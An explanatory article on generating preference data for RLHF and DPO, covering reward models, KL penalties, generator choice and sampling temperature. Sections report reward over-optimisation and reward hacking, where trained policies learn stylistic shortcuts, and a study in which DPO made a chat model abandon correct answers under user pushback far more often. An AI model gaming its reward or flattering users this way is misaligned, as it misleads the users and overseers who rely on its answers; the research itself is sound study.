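# Generating preference data for RLHF: sampling temperature, token limits and the labelling judge

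## What a preference dataset is and what it is used for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers apply it late in training, after the model has learned to write fluently from a large body of text and, usually, has been trained on example answers. The judgements are collected in a preference dataset, a long list of prompts, each with two answers and a label showing which is better. People made these labels in the early projects. Language models now make many of them, though the method is still called RLHF.

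Nobody has found a formula for the quality of an answer that a computer could optimise directly, so preference datasets use comparisons between answers instead. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the intuition that it is far easier for both people and models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

### One prompt from start to finish

The sample prompt in Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the course accompanying the textbook, asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. A language model, the generator, writes two answers, or completions. It builds each one token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), drawing each token at random according to its probability, so its answers to the same prompt can differ. One completion explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions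 only that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". A judge, which may be a person, a language model with written instructions, or an existing scoring model, then picks the better completion. Here it picks the first, and the dataset gains one record containing the prompt, the chosen completion and the rejected completion.

A preference record holds less detail than the judgement behind it. Lambert notes that some early projects asked people to mark their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced the answer to better or worse for training. "Chosen" means only that a completion was preferred to the other one in the pair. Both completions may be wrong, or both right, and a model can still learn something from the pair.

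A reward model learns from many thousands of such records to give any completion a numerical score. The policy, which is the model the developers want to improve, then writes new completions during its own training. The reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring text more likely. The blue-sky pair influences the finished model only through these scores.

### How pairs become scores

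The usual bridge from "A is better than B" to a number is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from match results. It assumes that every completion has one hidden score r, and that the judge prefers A to B with probability

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

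Nobody observes the hidden scores, so the reward model has to estimate them. It is normally a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number after reading the prompt and the completion. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs,

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. The table gives the loss and its slope at four margins. The slope measures how strongly one pair pushes the two scores apart.

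| Margin | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Training on a pair changes the reward model a lot when the model's ordering differs from the label, even if the label is wrong, and very little when the ordering already matches the label by a wide margin.

Each record contains only a winner and a loser, so the 73% comes from many similar pairs. If the more precise answer wins 73 of 100 near-identical comparisons, the total loss is lowest when the two answers' scores differ by about 1. If it wins all 100, the loss has no minimum, and further training keeps widening the gap. Developers usually stop after one pass through the data because reward models overfit quickly.

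The loss depends only on differences between scores, so scores of 2 and 1 fit the data exactly as well as scores of 102 and 101. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that even adding a different constant for every prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. A score of 4 for an answer to a cooking question and 2 for an answer to a legal one therefore don't show which answer is better. Developers often choose the zero point themselves. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) shifted their scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero.

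Lambert considers the Bradley–Terry model only a useful approximation. It gives each completion to a prompt a single score, so if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A must beat C even more often. Judges who want different things from an answer may not follow this pattern, and a single score can only average over their preferences.

### Training the policy on the scores

A policy that chased the score alone could drift anywhere. The standard objective therefore charges it for moving away from the model it started as:

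maximise: average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a completion generated by the policy π, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's completions. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy puts more probability on completions that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

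In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their final 1.3-billion-parameter policy with β at 0.05 and ended at a KL of 18, so the KL penalty reduced its reward by 0.9 points on average. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a lead of 0.9 corresponds to a 71% preference, so the penalty is not small. The researchers used it to stop the policy collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its output close to the text on which the reward model had trained. It is less clear whether the penalty improves quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that in their set-up it acted much like stopping the training early, though they warned that the result might depend on their settings.

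Stiennon and colleagues optimised this objective with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that updates the policy in small steps. Best-of-N is much simpler and needs no training. It draws N completions from an unchanged model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This also shifts the output away from the starting model, by a KL of at most log N − (N − 1)/N. That bound is about 1.2 for N = 8 and only 5.2 for N = 512. The selected completions can also go back to the judge to form new pairs for a dataset.

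Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution of the KL-penalised objective, in which the best policy multiplies the reference's probability for each completion by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Read backwards, that equation expresses the reward through the policy: r equals β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between completions to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

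DPO loss = −log sigmoid( β log[π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)] )

Each β log[…] term is an implicit reward. The log ratio measures how much more likely a completion is under the policy than under the reference, and β converts it into reward units. The rest of the formula is the same as the reward-model loss. With β at 0.1, a policy that has raised the log-probability of the chosen completion by 4 and lowered that of the rejected one by 6, relative to the reference, has a margin of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and predicts the recorded choice with 73% probability.

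DPO depends on the dataset more directly than the older method does, because the policy learns from the stored completions instead of generating its own during training. The derivation also assumes that the reference model generated those completions. When Rafailov and colleagues had a dataset from another model, they first trained a reference model on its chosen completions to reduce the mismatch. The loss rewards only a wider gap between the chosen and rejected completions. As the chapter on DPO in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, training can therefore lower the probability of both, as long as the rejected one falls further, and the lost probability then goes to text that no judge has compared.

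### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model learns from a finite number of pairs, so it scores some completions wrongly. Training a language model against it favours completions with high scores, including those it has scored too high by mistake. At first, most of the increase in score reflects better completions. With further training, more of the increase comes from the reward model's mistakes, until the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure declines. This is called over-optimisation.

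Stiennon and colleagues saw this in 2020. They trained several summarising policies against one reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training against the reward model improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were the opposite of what people preferred.

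Repeating such a test with people is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a large reward model and treated its verdicts as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models on its labels. In such experiments, the large model is called the gold judge and the small one the proxy. Later work has used the same set-up to derive scaling laws. In one of these, from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the number of comparisons limits how far a policy can usefully move. Over-optimisation also occurs in DPO-type methods, which do not use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) documents this, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality.

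### From hired labellers to language models

Later human labelling followed the example of the summarising project. Stiennon and colleagues took posts from the forum site Reddit, gathered summaries from several versions of their own models and from the people who wrote the posts, and sent pairs to hired labellers in large batches. The training set had 64,832 comparisons and took thousands of hours to label. The team had no systematic plan for which models to sample and, by their own account, chose what seemed best at the time. Labellers agreed with one another on 72% of the training comparisons. A majority vote of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually bought one label per pair and spent the money on more pairs. People preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with this feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against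 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated examples.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to general instructions in 2022 to train the InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors worked through some 33,000 prompts, ranking between four and nine completions at a time, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all into one pool, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step. Labellers again agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so even a perfect copy of one labeller's judgements would often differ from another's.

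Researchers began using language models to label preference data the same year. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, credit Bai and colleagues with the first use, in an assistant whose harmlessness labels came from a model and whose helpfulness labels came from people. In Dubois, Li and colleagues' *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a pool of prompted models labelled 1,000 outputs for $6, about a fiftieth of the human price. GPT-4 with a single prompt matched human verdicts 65% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other (66%). Most popular datasets for DPO-style training, including UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 data, now have model-made labels. The leading laboratories have not made public how they balance human and model labels.

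### What the builder of a dataset decides

Whoever does the judging, five choices shape the records before any training starts.

- The generator, or generators. Dubois and colleagues took both completions from one fine-tuned model, while Stiennon and colleagues mixed old policies, new policies, best-of-N winners and human writing.
- The sampling temperature, a number that flattens the generator's token probabilities when high and sharpens them when low. Stiennon and colleagues drew their best-of-N candidates at 0.7, and Aouad and colleagues sampled at 1.
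- The token limit, beyond which a completion stops whether or not it has finished. The Reddit task called for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens; an essay or a proof needs far more room.
- Which completions to compare. Ouyang and colleagues kept every pair in a ranking. Aouad and colleagues drew 600 completions per prompt and split them into 300 pairs with no completion used twice.
- The judge: a contractor, a prompted language model, or a reward model such as the 70-billion-parameter one that labelled all of Aouad and colleagues' pairs.

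## Which models write the completions

A model trained on preference pairs learns every consistent difference between the chosen and rejected completions. If one model wrote all the chosen completions and another wrote all the rejected ones, the label would correlate with accuracy, but also with length, use of bullet points and anything else that differs between the two models. Dataset builders mostly use one of three arrangements: the policy writes both completions, a pool of models writes them for a judge to rank, or two fixed models write them and the larger model's completion is always labelled as chosen.

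### The policy as its own generator

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used a simple version of the first arrangement in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*. They sampled two completions from the current policy for each prompt in an existing dataset, at a temperature of 0.7. PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter model built to compare two answers, picked the better one. A round of DPO on these pairs produced a new policy, which could then generate the pairs for the next round.

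### A pool of models and a judge

UltraFeedback, released in 2023, set the pattern of collecting completions from a pool of different kinds of language models, with four completions for each of its 63,967 prompts. GPT-4 scored every completion for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The version of the dataset made for DPO uses the completion with the highest overall score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected.

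The Allen Institute for AI built the data for Tülu 3, its 2024 family of open models, in much the same way. For every prompt, the developers drew four models at random from a pool of open and proprietary ones. GPT-4o rated each completion from 1 to 5 on UltraFeedback's four aspects. The developers took the completion with the highest mean rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower means.

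The developers also added on-policy data. For some prompts, one completion came from the partly trained Tülu model they were about to tune and the other came from an outside model. These pairs made up 19,444 of the 116,355 in the starting mix, which later grew to about 271,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model.

### A fixed pair and no judge

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) uses two Qwen 2.5 models to answer the Tülu 3 prompts. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters, writes every chosen completion, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version writes every rejected one. Because the choice is fixed in advance, the recipe needs no labels. The paper estimates that GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000. Generation takes about 6% of the computation that the original Tülu 3 recipe needed.

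The recipe depends on the larger of two related models giving the better answer often enough for model size to serve as the preference label. GPT-4o later relabelled the pairs, and its labels matched the size-based ones 80.5% of the time.

### The case for on-policy data, and its limits

When the policy writes its own pairs at the start of each round, the data exactly meet DPO's assumption about where the completions come from. The rejected completions are also mistakes the policy actually makes, whereas lowering the probability of a bad answer it would never have given changes little. On one set of prompts, Tülu 3 reports a higher average benchmark score when the pairs included on-policy completions than when other models wrote them all.

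Sun and colleagues found that the advantage depends on the policy. They trained each model either on its own completions or on UltraFeedback's, and PairRM labelled both sets. The table gives their length-corrected win rates, in per cent, on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4.

| Policy | Before training | After UltraFeedback completions | After its own completions |
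|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Zephyr-7B after a round on UltraFeedback | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from training on its own completions as from training on the pool's. Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B got worse when trained on their own completions. Zephyr did better with the pool's completions at first, but once training on those had improved it, it did much better with its own.

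Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. A weak policy seldom writes a good answer, so most pairs of its own completions contain two poor ones. It therefore needs varied examples from other sources first. A policy that writes well gains more from finer comparisons among good answers.

They tested the explanation by training Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3. These pairs were off-policy for Zephyr, but the two completions in each pair resembled each other much as on-policy ones do, and their quality was higher than UltraFeedback's. In the first round, the Llama-3 pairs added 5.4 points, close to the 5.6 from Zephyr's own completions and far below the 12.7 from the pool. In the second round, they added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 from the pool and 12.5 from Zephyr's own completions. A good part of the apparent benefit of on-policy data therefore comes from the characteristics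 of the completions, regardless of which model wrote them. The second-round difference of about four points between Zephyr's completions and Llama-3's may be the true value of having the policy write them.

The two-stage account also yields a test for which data to use. The policy generates two completions per prompt, the judge compares each with the two stored in the pool, and training uses whichever set wins more often. On 2,000 prompts, this takes about 3% of the compute of one training pass. The test picked the better data for all the untrained policies in the table. It failed for a Zephyr model that had already trained for one round on its own completions. There it picked the model's own completions again, although the pool helped more (8.5 points against 5.5). The result also depends on the judge, and PairRM is a very small one.

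Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested instead how much on-policy data help when the other completions are good or bad. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the Tülu model before preference training, and used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to sort five completions per prompt by quality. When the chosen completions were strong, replacing 10% of the data with on-policy pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. When they were weak, the same change raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Replacing 20% gave no further improvement in either case. In the strong setting, however, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 58.6% to 56.7%.

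The on-policy completions in that experiment served as the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues show mathematically that DPO with a small β comes close to imitating the chosen completions if those stay fixed while the policy keeps supplying fresh rejected ones. Their measurements agree fairly well, with a win rate of 37.6% for this kind of DPO and 35.8% for imitation. On-policy rejected completions therefore can't make up for poor chosen ones.

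### How a weak pair can improve a stronger policy

Geng and colleagues' recipe looks hopeless by that standard, because its chosen completions come from a model no better overall than the policy. A result from Pan and colleagues helps to explain why it can work all the same. If the chosen and rejected completions are independent draws from two distributions, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

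π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × [π_chosen(y|x) / π_rejected(y|x)]^(1/β)

With a fixed pair of generators, π_chosen is the larger model and π_rejected the smaller one. The policy starts from the reference and moves in the direction in which the larger model differs from the smaller. The formula does not limit the policy to the larger model's level. A small β also magnifies the difference, since β = 0.1 raises the ratio π_chosen/π_rejected to the tenth power. Real training moves the policy in the same direction but stops well before the formula's optimum.

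Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer before Geng and colleagues trained it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. After training, it averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Training the original model to imitate the three-heading answers instead lowered the average to 4.4, and DPO on pairs with three headings in each answer left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

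The effect on general ability was similar but smaller. Tülu-3-8B-SFT averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. Training on the Qwen 3B-over-1.5B pairs raised the average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the official Tülu 3 data, which used large generators and GPT-4o labels. Llama pairs (3B over 1B) reached 61.1. Replacing the size-based labels on the best set with GPT-4o's gave 62.9, so using a judge did not improve the average here.

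Geng and colleagues built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models to find out what makes a preference pair useful. GPT-4o scored samples from each model on Tülu 3's five-point scale. The trained policy's performance rose with the gap between the two models' average scores, up to about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. Two datasets made the policy worse than before training. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen completions, while the rejected ones came from the 32-billion model in one and the 14-billion model in the other. During training on these datasets, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected completions both fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does most harm when both completions are far better than anything the policy writes, because the policy then learns to avoid good answers.

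This finding is hard to reconcile with that of Pan and colleagues, who trained the same starting model and concluded that the quality of the chosen completion matters most. In their cleanest comparison, raising the quality of the chosen completions at an equal score gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while widening the gap with identical chosen completions added only 0.8 to 1.4. The two findings may cover different ranges of completion quality. Geng and colleagues also saw smaller gains when the model generating the chosen completions was clearly weaker than the policy, and little benefit from extra quality once that model matched the policy. Pan and colleagues drew partly on the original UltraFeedback, whose generators date from 2023 or earlier, so their low-quality tiers may well be worse than a 2024 policy's own completions.

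### Olmo 3 uses both methods

The Allen Institute for AI used size-based pairs for Olmo 3, which it released in November 2025. The developers had first trained the reasoning version to imitate Qwen3 32B, one of the few strong open models that show their reasoning, but this lowered Olmo's scores. The model had apparently already learned what it could from imitation. The same Qwen3 32B completions became useful once the developers paired them with much worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B.

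Upgrading the generators in a pool raises the quality of both completions in a pair. If the weaker completion improves as much as the stronger one, the contrast that drives the training does not grow, and may even shrink.

The developers combined the two methods for the ordinary chat version. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists 125,000 pairs that prefer a Qwen3 32B completion to a Qwen3 0.6B one, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the completions of 23 open models, and 10,000 pairs of longer conversations. The selection procedure for the GPT-4.1 pairs accounted for the size of the quality gap. The developers found that the two large parts complemented each other and that neither could simply replace the other.

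### What else the larger model does differently

A fixed pair guarantees that the label follows the generator, and a generator has habits as well as abilities. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much those habits reveal. Take any feature of style that a completion either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. Let p_c be the share of the chosen generator's completions that have it and p_r the share of the rejected generator's. Now try to guess the label from this feature alone. If only one completion has it, guess that one as chosen. If both have it or neither does, toss a coin. The guess is right with probability

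Acc = P(only the chosen one has it) + ½ P(both or neither)
= p_c(1 − p_r) + ½ [p_c p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r)]
= ½ + ½ (p_c − p_r)

If the rejected generator shows the feature more often, the guesser does better by betting on its absence. The general result is therefore

Acc = ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

Suppose the larger model's completion is always the chosen one, and the larger model uses bulleted lists in 80% of its completions while the smaller one uses them in 30%. Only the chosen completion has a list in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs. Both have one in 24% and neither does in 14%, and guessing at random is right for half of those 38%, or 19%. Picking the completion with a list, and guessing when that doesn't settle it, therefore predicts 56 + 19 = 75% of the labels without checking whether the answers are correct.

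More data doesn't help, because the two shares stay the same however many prompts the models answer. An average over the dataset can hide the problem. If the larger model uses lists in 80% of its maths answers and 30% of its coding answers, and the smaller one does the reverse, the overall shares are equal when the two subjects are equally common. But the feature still predicts 75% of the labels within each subject, and a policy can easily distinguish maths questions from coding ones.

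When a pool of models writes the completions, the completion with a list sometimes wins and sometimes loses, so the style differences between winners and losers partly cancel. They cancel completely only if style is unrelated to quality. If stronger models also tend to write longer answers, longer answers will win more often even with a perfect judge.

### A direct test against a pool with a judge

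Curci and colleagues then measured how much benefit is lost when a single pair of models writes all the completions. They started with the preference dataset made for OLMo2-1B-SFT, an earlier and much smaller Allen Institute model, in which a judge had ranked completions from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the completions with those of one pair, always labelling the larger model's completion as preferred, and repeated this for five different pairs. The original dataset raised the model's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, from 38.75, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average. The best pair, Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, raised it by 0.67 points, and the worst, OLMo2 7B over 1B, lowered it by 0.88. Most of the difference between the original and single-pair datasets was in following precise instructions (+7.79 against −0.31) and in school mathematics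 (+6.29 against +0.50).

Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, showed the same ordering. All six improved when trained on the original dataset. When trained on pairs in which Qwen3 4B's completion was preferred to Qwen3 0.6B's, three got worse and the other three improved less than they had with the original dataset.

Meanwhile, the training statistics looked excellent. Reward accuracy, the share of training pairs in which the policy's implicit reward puts the chosen completion first, was about 27% higher with the single pairs than with the other kind of data. The policies had become very good at telling chosen completions from rejected ones but had hardly improved at anything else. Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking, and it would be expected if the policies had learned to recognise features typical of the larger model's completions.

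Length is the most obvious habit. The chosen completion was the longer one in 82% of pairs in the Qwen3 4B-over-0.6B data, with a median difference of 510 characters. The figure was 87% for a Gemma model pair and 55% for the original dataset. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the model pair with the worst result on OLMo2-1B-SFT was OLMo2 7B-over-1B, where the chosen completion was longer in only 48% of pairs and the median difference was zero.

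The researchers examined the formatting of completions for school maths problems. They recorded eleven features, including bold text, numbered lists and the marker before a final answer, and trained a simple classifier on these features to separate chosen from rejected completions. They measured how often it ranked a random chosen completion above a random rejected one, where guessing gives 50%. It reached 83% on an OLMo2 pair with almost no difference in length and 100% on another pair that they picked as an extreme example.

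This is strong evidence that a shortcut exists, but weaker evidence that it caused the policies' poor results, because nobody removed the formatting differences and retrained. Curci and colleagues thought that impractical on such a mixed dataset, so they tested the explanation indirectly by adding more generators, still without a judge.

They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores. For each prompt they drew two different tiers, then one model from each, and labelled the completion from the higher tier as chosen. The table gives the change in average score over seven benchmarks for the four models they trained this way.

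| Trained model | Pool with a judge | Single pair (average of five) | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

With the extra generators, the first two models recovered over a third of what they had lost with the single pairs. Qwen1.5-4B recovered about a sixth, and Mistral recovered nothing. Instruction following improved for all four. The tiers may be one reason the recovery is only partial. The three models in the top tier always write chosen completions, and the three in the bottom tier always write rejected ones. Only the middle three write both, so knowing the generator is still enough to predict the label most of the time. A judge that reads the completions can choose a weak model's completion when it is the better one.

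### Why the two experiments disagree

Geng and colleagues found that a fixed pair matches a judged pool, while Curci and colleagues found that it falls far short. Only Geng and colleagues included AlpacaEval 2, where the judge may reward style, but this does not explain the tie they found. On the other ten benchmarks in their study, the size-based pairs and the Tülu 3 data both average 66.1.

The studies differ more in the policies they trained. Geng and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters straight after supervised fine-tuning. They also tried OLMo-2-7B-SFT, with prompts from its own preference dataset, and again the fixed pair matched the judged pool (55.0 against 54.8). The closest counterpart in Curci and colleagues' study has 1 billion parameters. For a policy this small, several of the pairs resemble those that did harm in Geng and colleagues' experiments. In Gemma2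 27B over 9B, for example, even the rejected completions come from a far better model than the policy. Curci and colleagues also trained some models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, but these were finished chat models that gained under two points even from the original dataset, so they offer little basis for comparison.

Policy size can't be the whole explanation, because pairs with a weak rejected generator, such as Qwen3 4B over 0.6B, also gave disappointing results. The choice of generators may matter too. Geng and colleagues got their best result from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, which are close in size and may be close in style. Neither study measured how well formatting predicts the labels in that pair, but Curci and colleagues' formula gives zero leakage for two generators with the same habits.

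Curci and colleagues found that size-based pairs did severe damage at learning rates that were safe with the original dataset. They therefore extended their search to lower rates, which made the comparison fairer, but a method this sensitive to learning rate can easily look good in one laboratory and bad in another. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.2 and discarded completions that hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. A low temperature makes a model's output more regular, which might make the shortcut easier to learn. But the temperature is unlikely to be decisive, since Geng and colleagues obtained a small gain (0.4 points) in a controlled test in which both generators always produced their most probable token.

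The policy and the choice of pair seem the most likely explanations for the different results. Two experiments would do much to separate their effects: training OLMo2-1B-SFT with Qwen 2.5 3B completions as chosen and Qwen 2.5 1.5B completions as rejected, and training OLMo-2-7B-SFT on the pairs that failed. Until someone runs them, a fixed pair is a cheap option that a builder should compare with judged data on the actual policy. Rising reward accuracy does not show that the fixed pair is working.

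### Habits that never appear in the data

The fixed pair has another drawback that benchmarks of ability would miss. Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it because the user objects. They asked Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter chat model 1,000 factual questions and answered each correct reply with one of eleven kinds of pushback. The model gave way 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

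Most of the increase came from the size-based half of the data. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen completions, is 22.5 times as likely to give way as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. A policy trained on those pairs alone gave way 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels without changing the completions, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across datasets from 15 pairs of generators, the log ratio of the two generators' rates of giving way explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained policy's rate.

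Only 4% of the pairs are conversations of more than one turn. A search found just 11 in which the user corrects a fact, and none of these shows the model giving way. Imitating the chosen completions produced less than half of the increase, so the contrast with the smaller model accounts for much of it, as the ratio in Pan and colleagues' formula would suggest. This also means that a builder can't find the problem by reading the pairs.

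A varied pool of models reduced the effect but did not remove it. Training on only the GPT-judged half of Olmo 3's data produced less than half of the full increase, probably because larger models both win more comparisons and give in to users more often. Blank and colleagues measured a slight fall in sycophancy after DPO with Tülu 3, whose pairs all come from a judged pool. When they replaced the completions with ones from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, using the same prompts, the sycophancy rate more than doubled.

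## Sampling temperature

A builder who has chosen a generator still has to decide how freely it samples. Sampling at temperature T raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one:

q(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ_j p(j)^(1/T)

At temperature T = 1, the generator samples tokens from the model's own probabilities. Lower values sharpen this distribution and higher values flatten it. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

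### A worked example

Suppose only three tokens can come next, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the formula squares each probability to get 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum, 0.54, gives about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. At T = 1.5 the exponent is 2/3, and the same steps give about 0.59, 0.25 and 0.16.

The probability that two samples pick the same token is the sum of the squared token probabilities, which is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 at T = 1. If a completion had 20 such tokens, all independent, two completions would be identical with probability 0.54^20, or about 4 in a million.

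| Temperature | Token probabilities | Same token once | Same 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 97% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 83% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 0.81, 0.14, 0.05 | 68% | 0.05% |
| 1.0 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 54% | 4 in a million |
| 1.5 | 0.59, 0.25, 0.16 | 43% | 5 in 100 million |

Real tokens are not independent. Many are nearly certain, such as the second half of a familiar name, and once two completions differ, the probabilities of their later tokens differ too. The table is therefore a poor guide to how often real completions match, but it shows how steeply the chance of a duplicate rises as the temperature falls.

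### Top-p sampling and the long tail

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, and most of them make no sense at any given point. Suppose the three tokens above share 99% of the probability and 100,000 others share the last 1% equally. At T = 1.5, the combined share of those 100,000 would rise to 62%. An equal split gives them the largest possible share, but the example shows why text becomes incoherent at high temperatures.

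Many recipes limit this with top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p, discards the rest and rescales. Software usually applies the temperature first, so the temperature affects how many tokens top-p keeps. With p = 0.9, the three-token example keeps two tokens at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the first token has probability 0.91, so it is the only one kept and every completion is the same.

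A temperature therefore means little without its top-p value. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which a small model continued Shakespeare's sonnets, with p = 0.9 and 20 random seeds per temperature. The continuations overlapped least with Shakespeare's text at T = 0.5 and most at about 1.5, a temperature that would seem too high for a generator without top-p. The results were less stable at 2.0.

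### What temperature does to a pair

At a low temperature, the two completions are often near-duplicates, so the judge has little basis for choosing between them. Suppose the quality of a model's answers to one prompt follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Two random answers then differ by about 0.11 on average, and a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks the better answer from a pair with that gap 53% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, the average gap is about 1.13, and the judge picks the better answer from such a pair 76% of the time, at the same cost per label.

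DPO also learns less from near-duplicates. Its loss depends on the difference between the two completions' log-probability ratios, so any prefix they share cancels out. If the completions are identical, the gradient is zero.

The variety a given temperature produces depends on the model and the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counts how many functionally different answers a model gives when sampled repeatedly. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the average from 3.46 to 4.20 in one task category and from 1.19 to 1.45 in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged between 1.02 and 1.57 across all eight categories, so most of its answers to a prompt were functionally the same. For a heavily trained chat model like this, temperature alone may not produce useful preference pairs.

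A high temperature widens the score gap between the chosen and rejected completions, but more of the gap comes from broken text. The judge is probably right to reject an answer that drifts into nonsense, but the policy would rarely have written that answer at an ordinary temperature, so learning to avoid it changes little. The chosen completion also gets worse because it is sampled at the same high temperature, and DPO raises its probability relative to the rejected one, errors included. In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), a reward model scored completions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote at temperatures of 0.7, 2 and 3, and the scores fell as the temperature rose. A theoretical analysis, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), suggests that this is a drawback because DPO's learning signal is stronger when good completions are frequent in the data.

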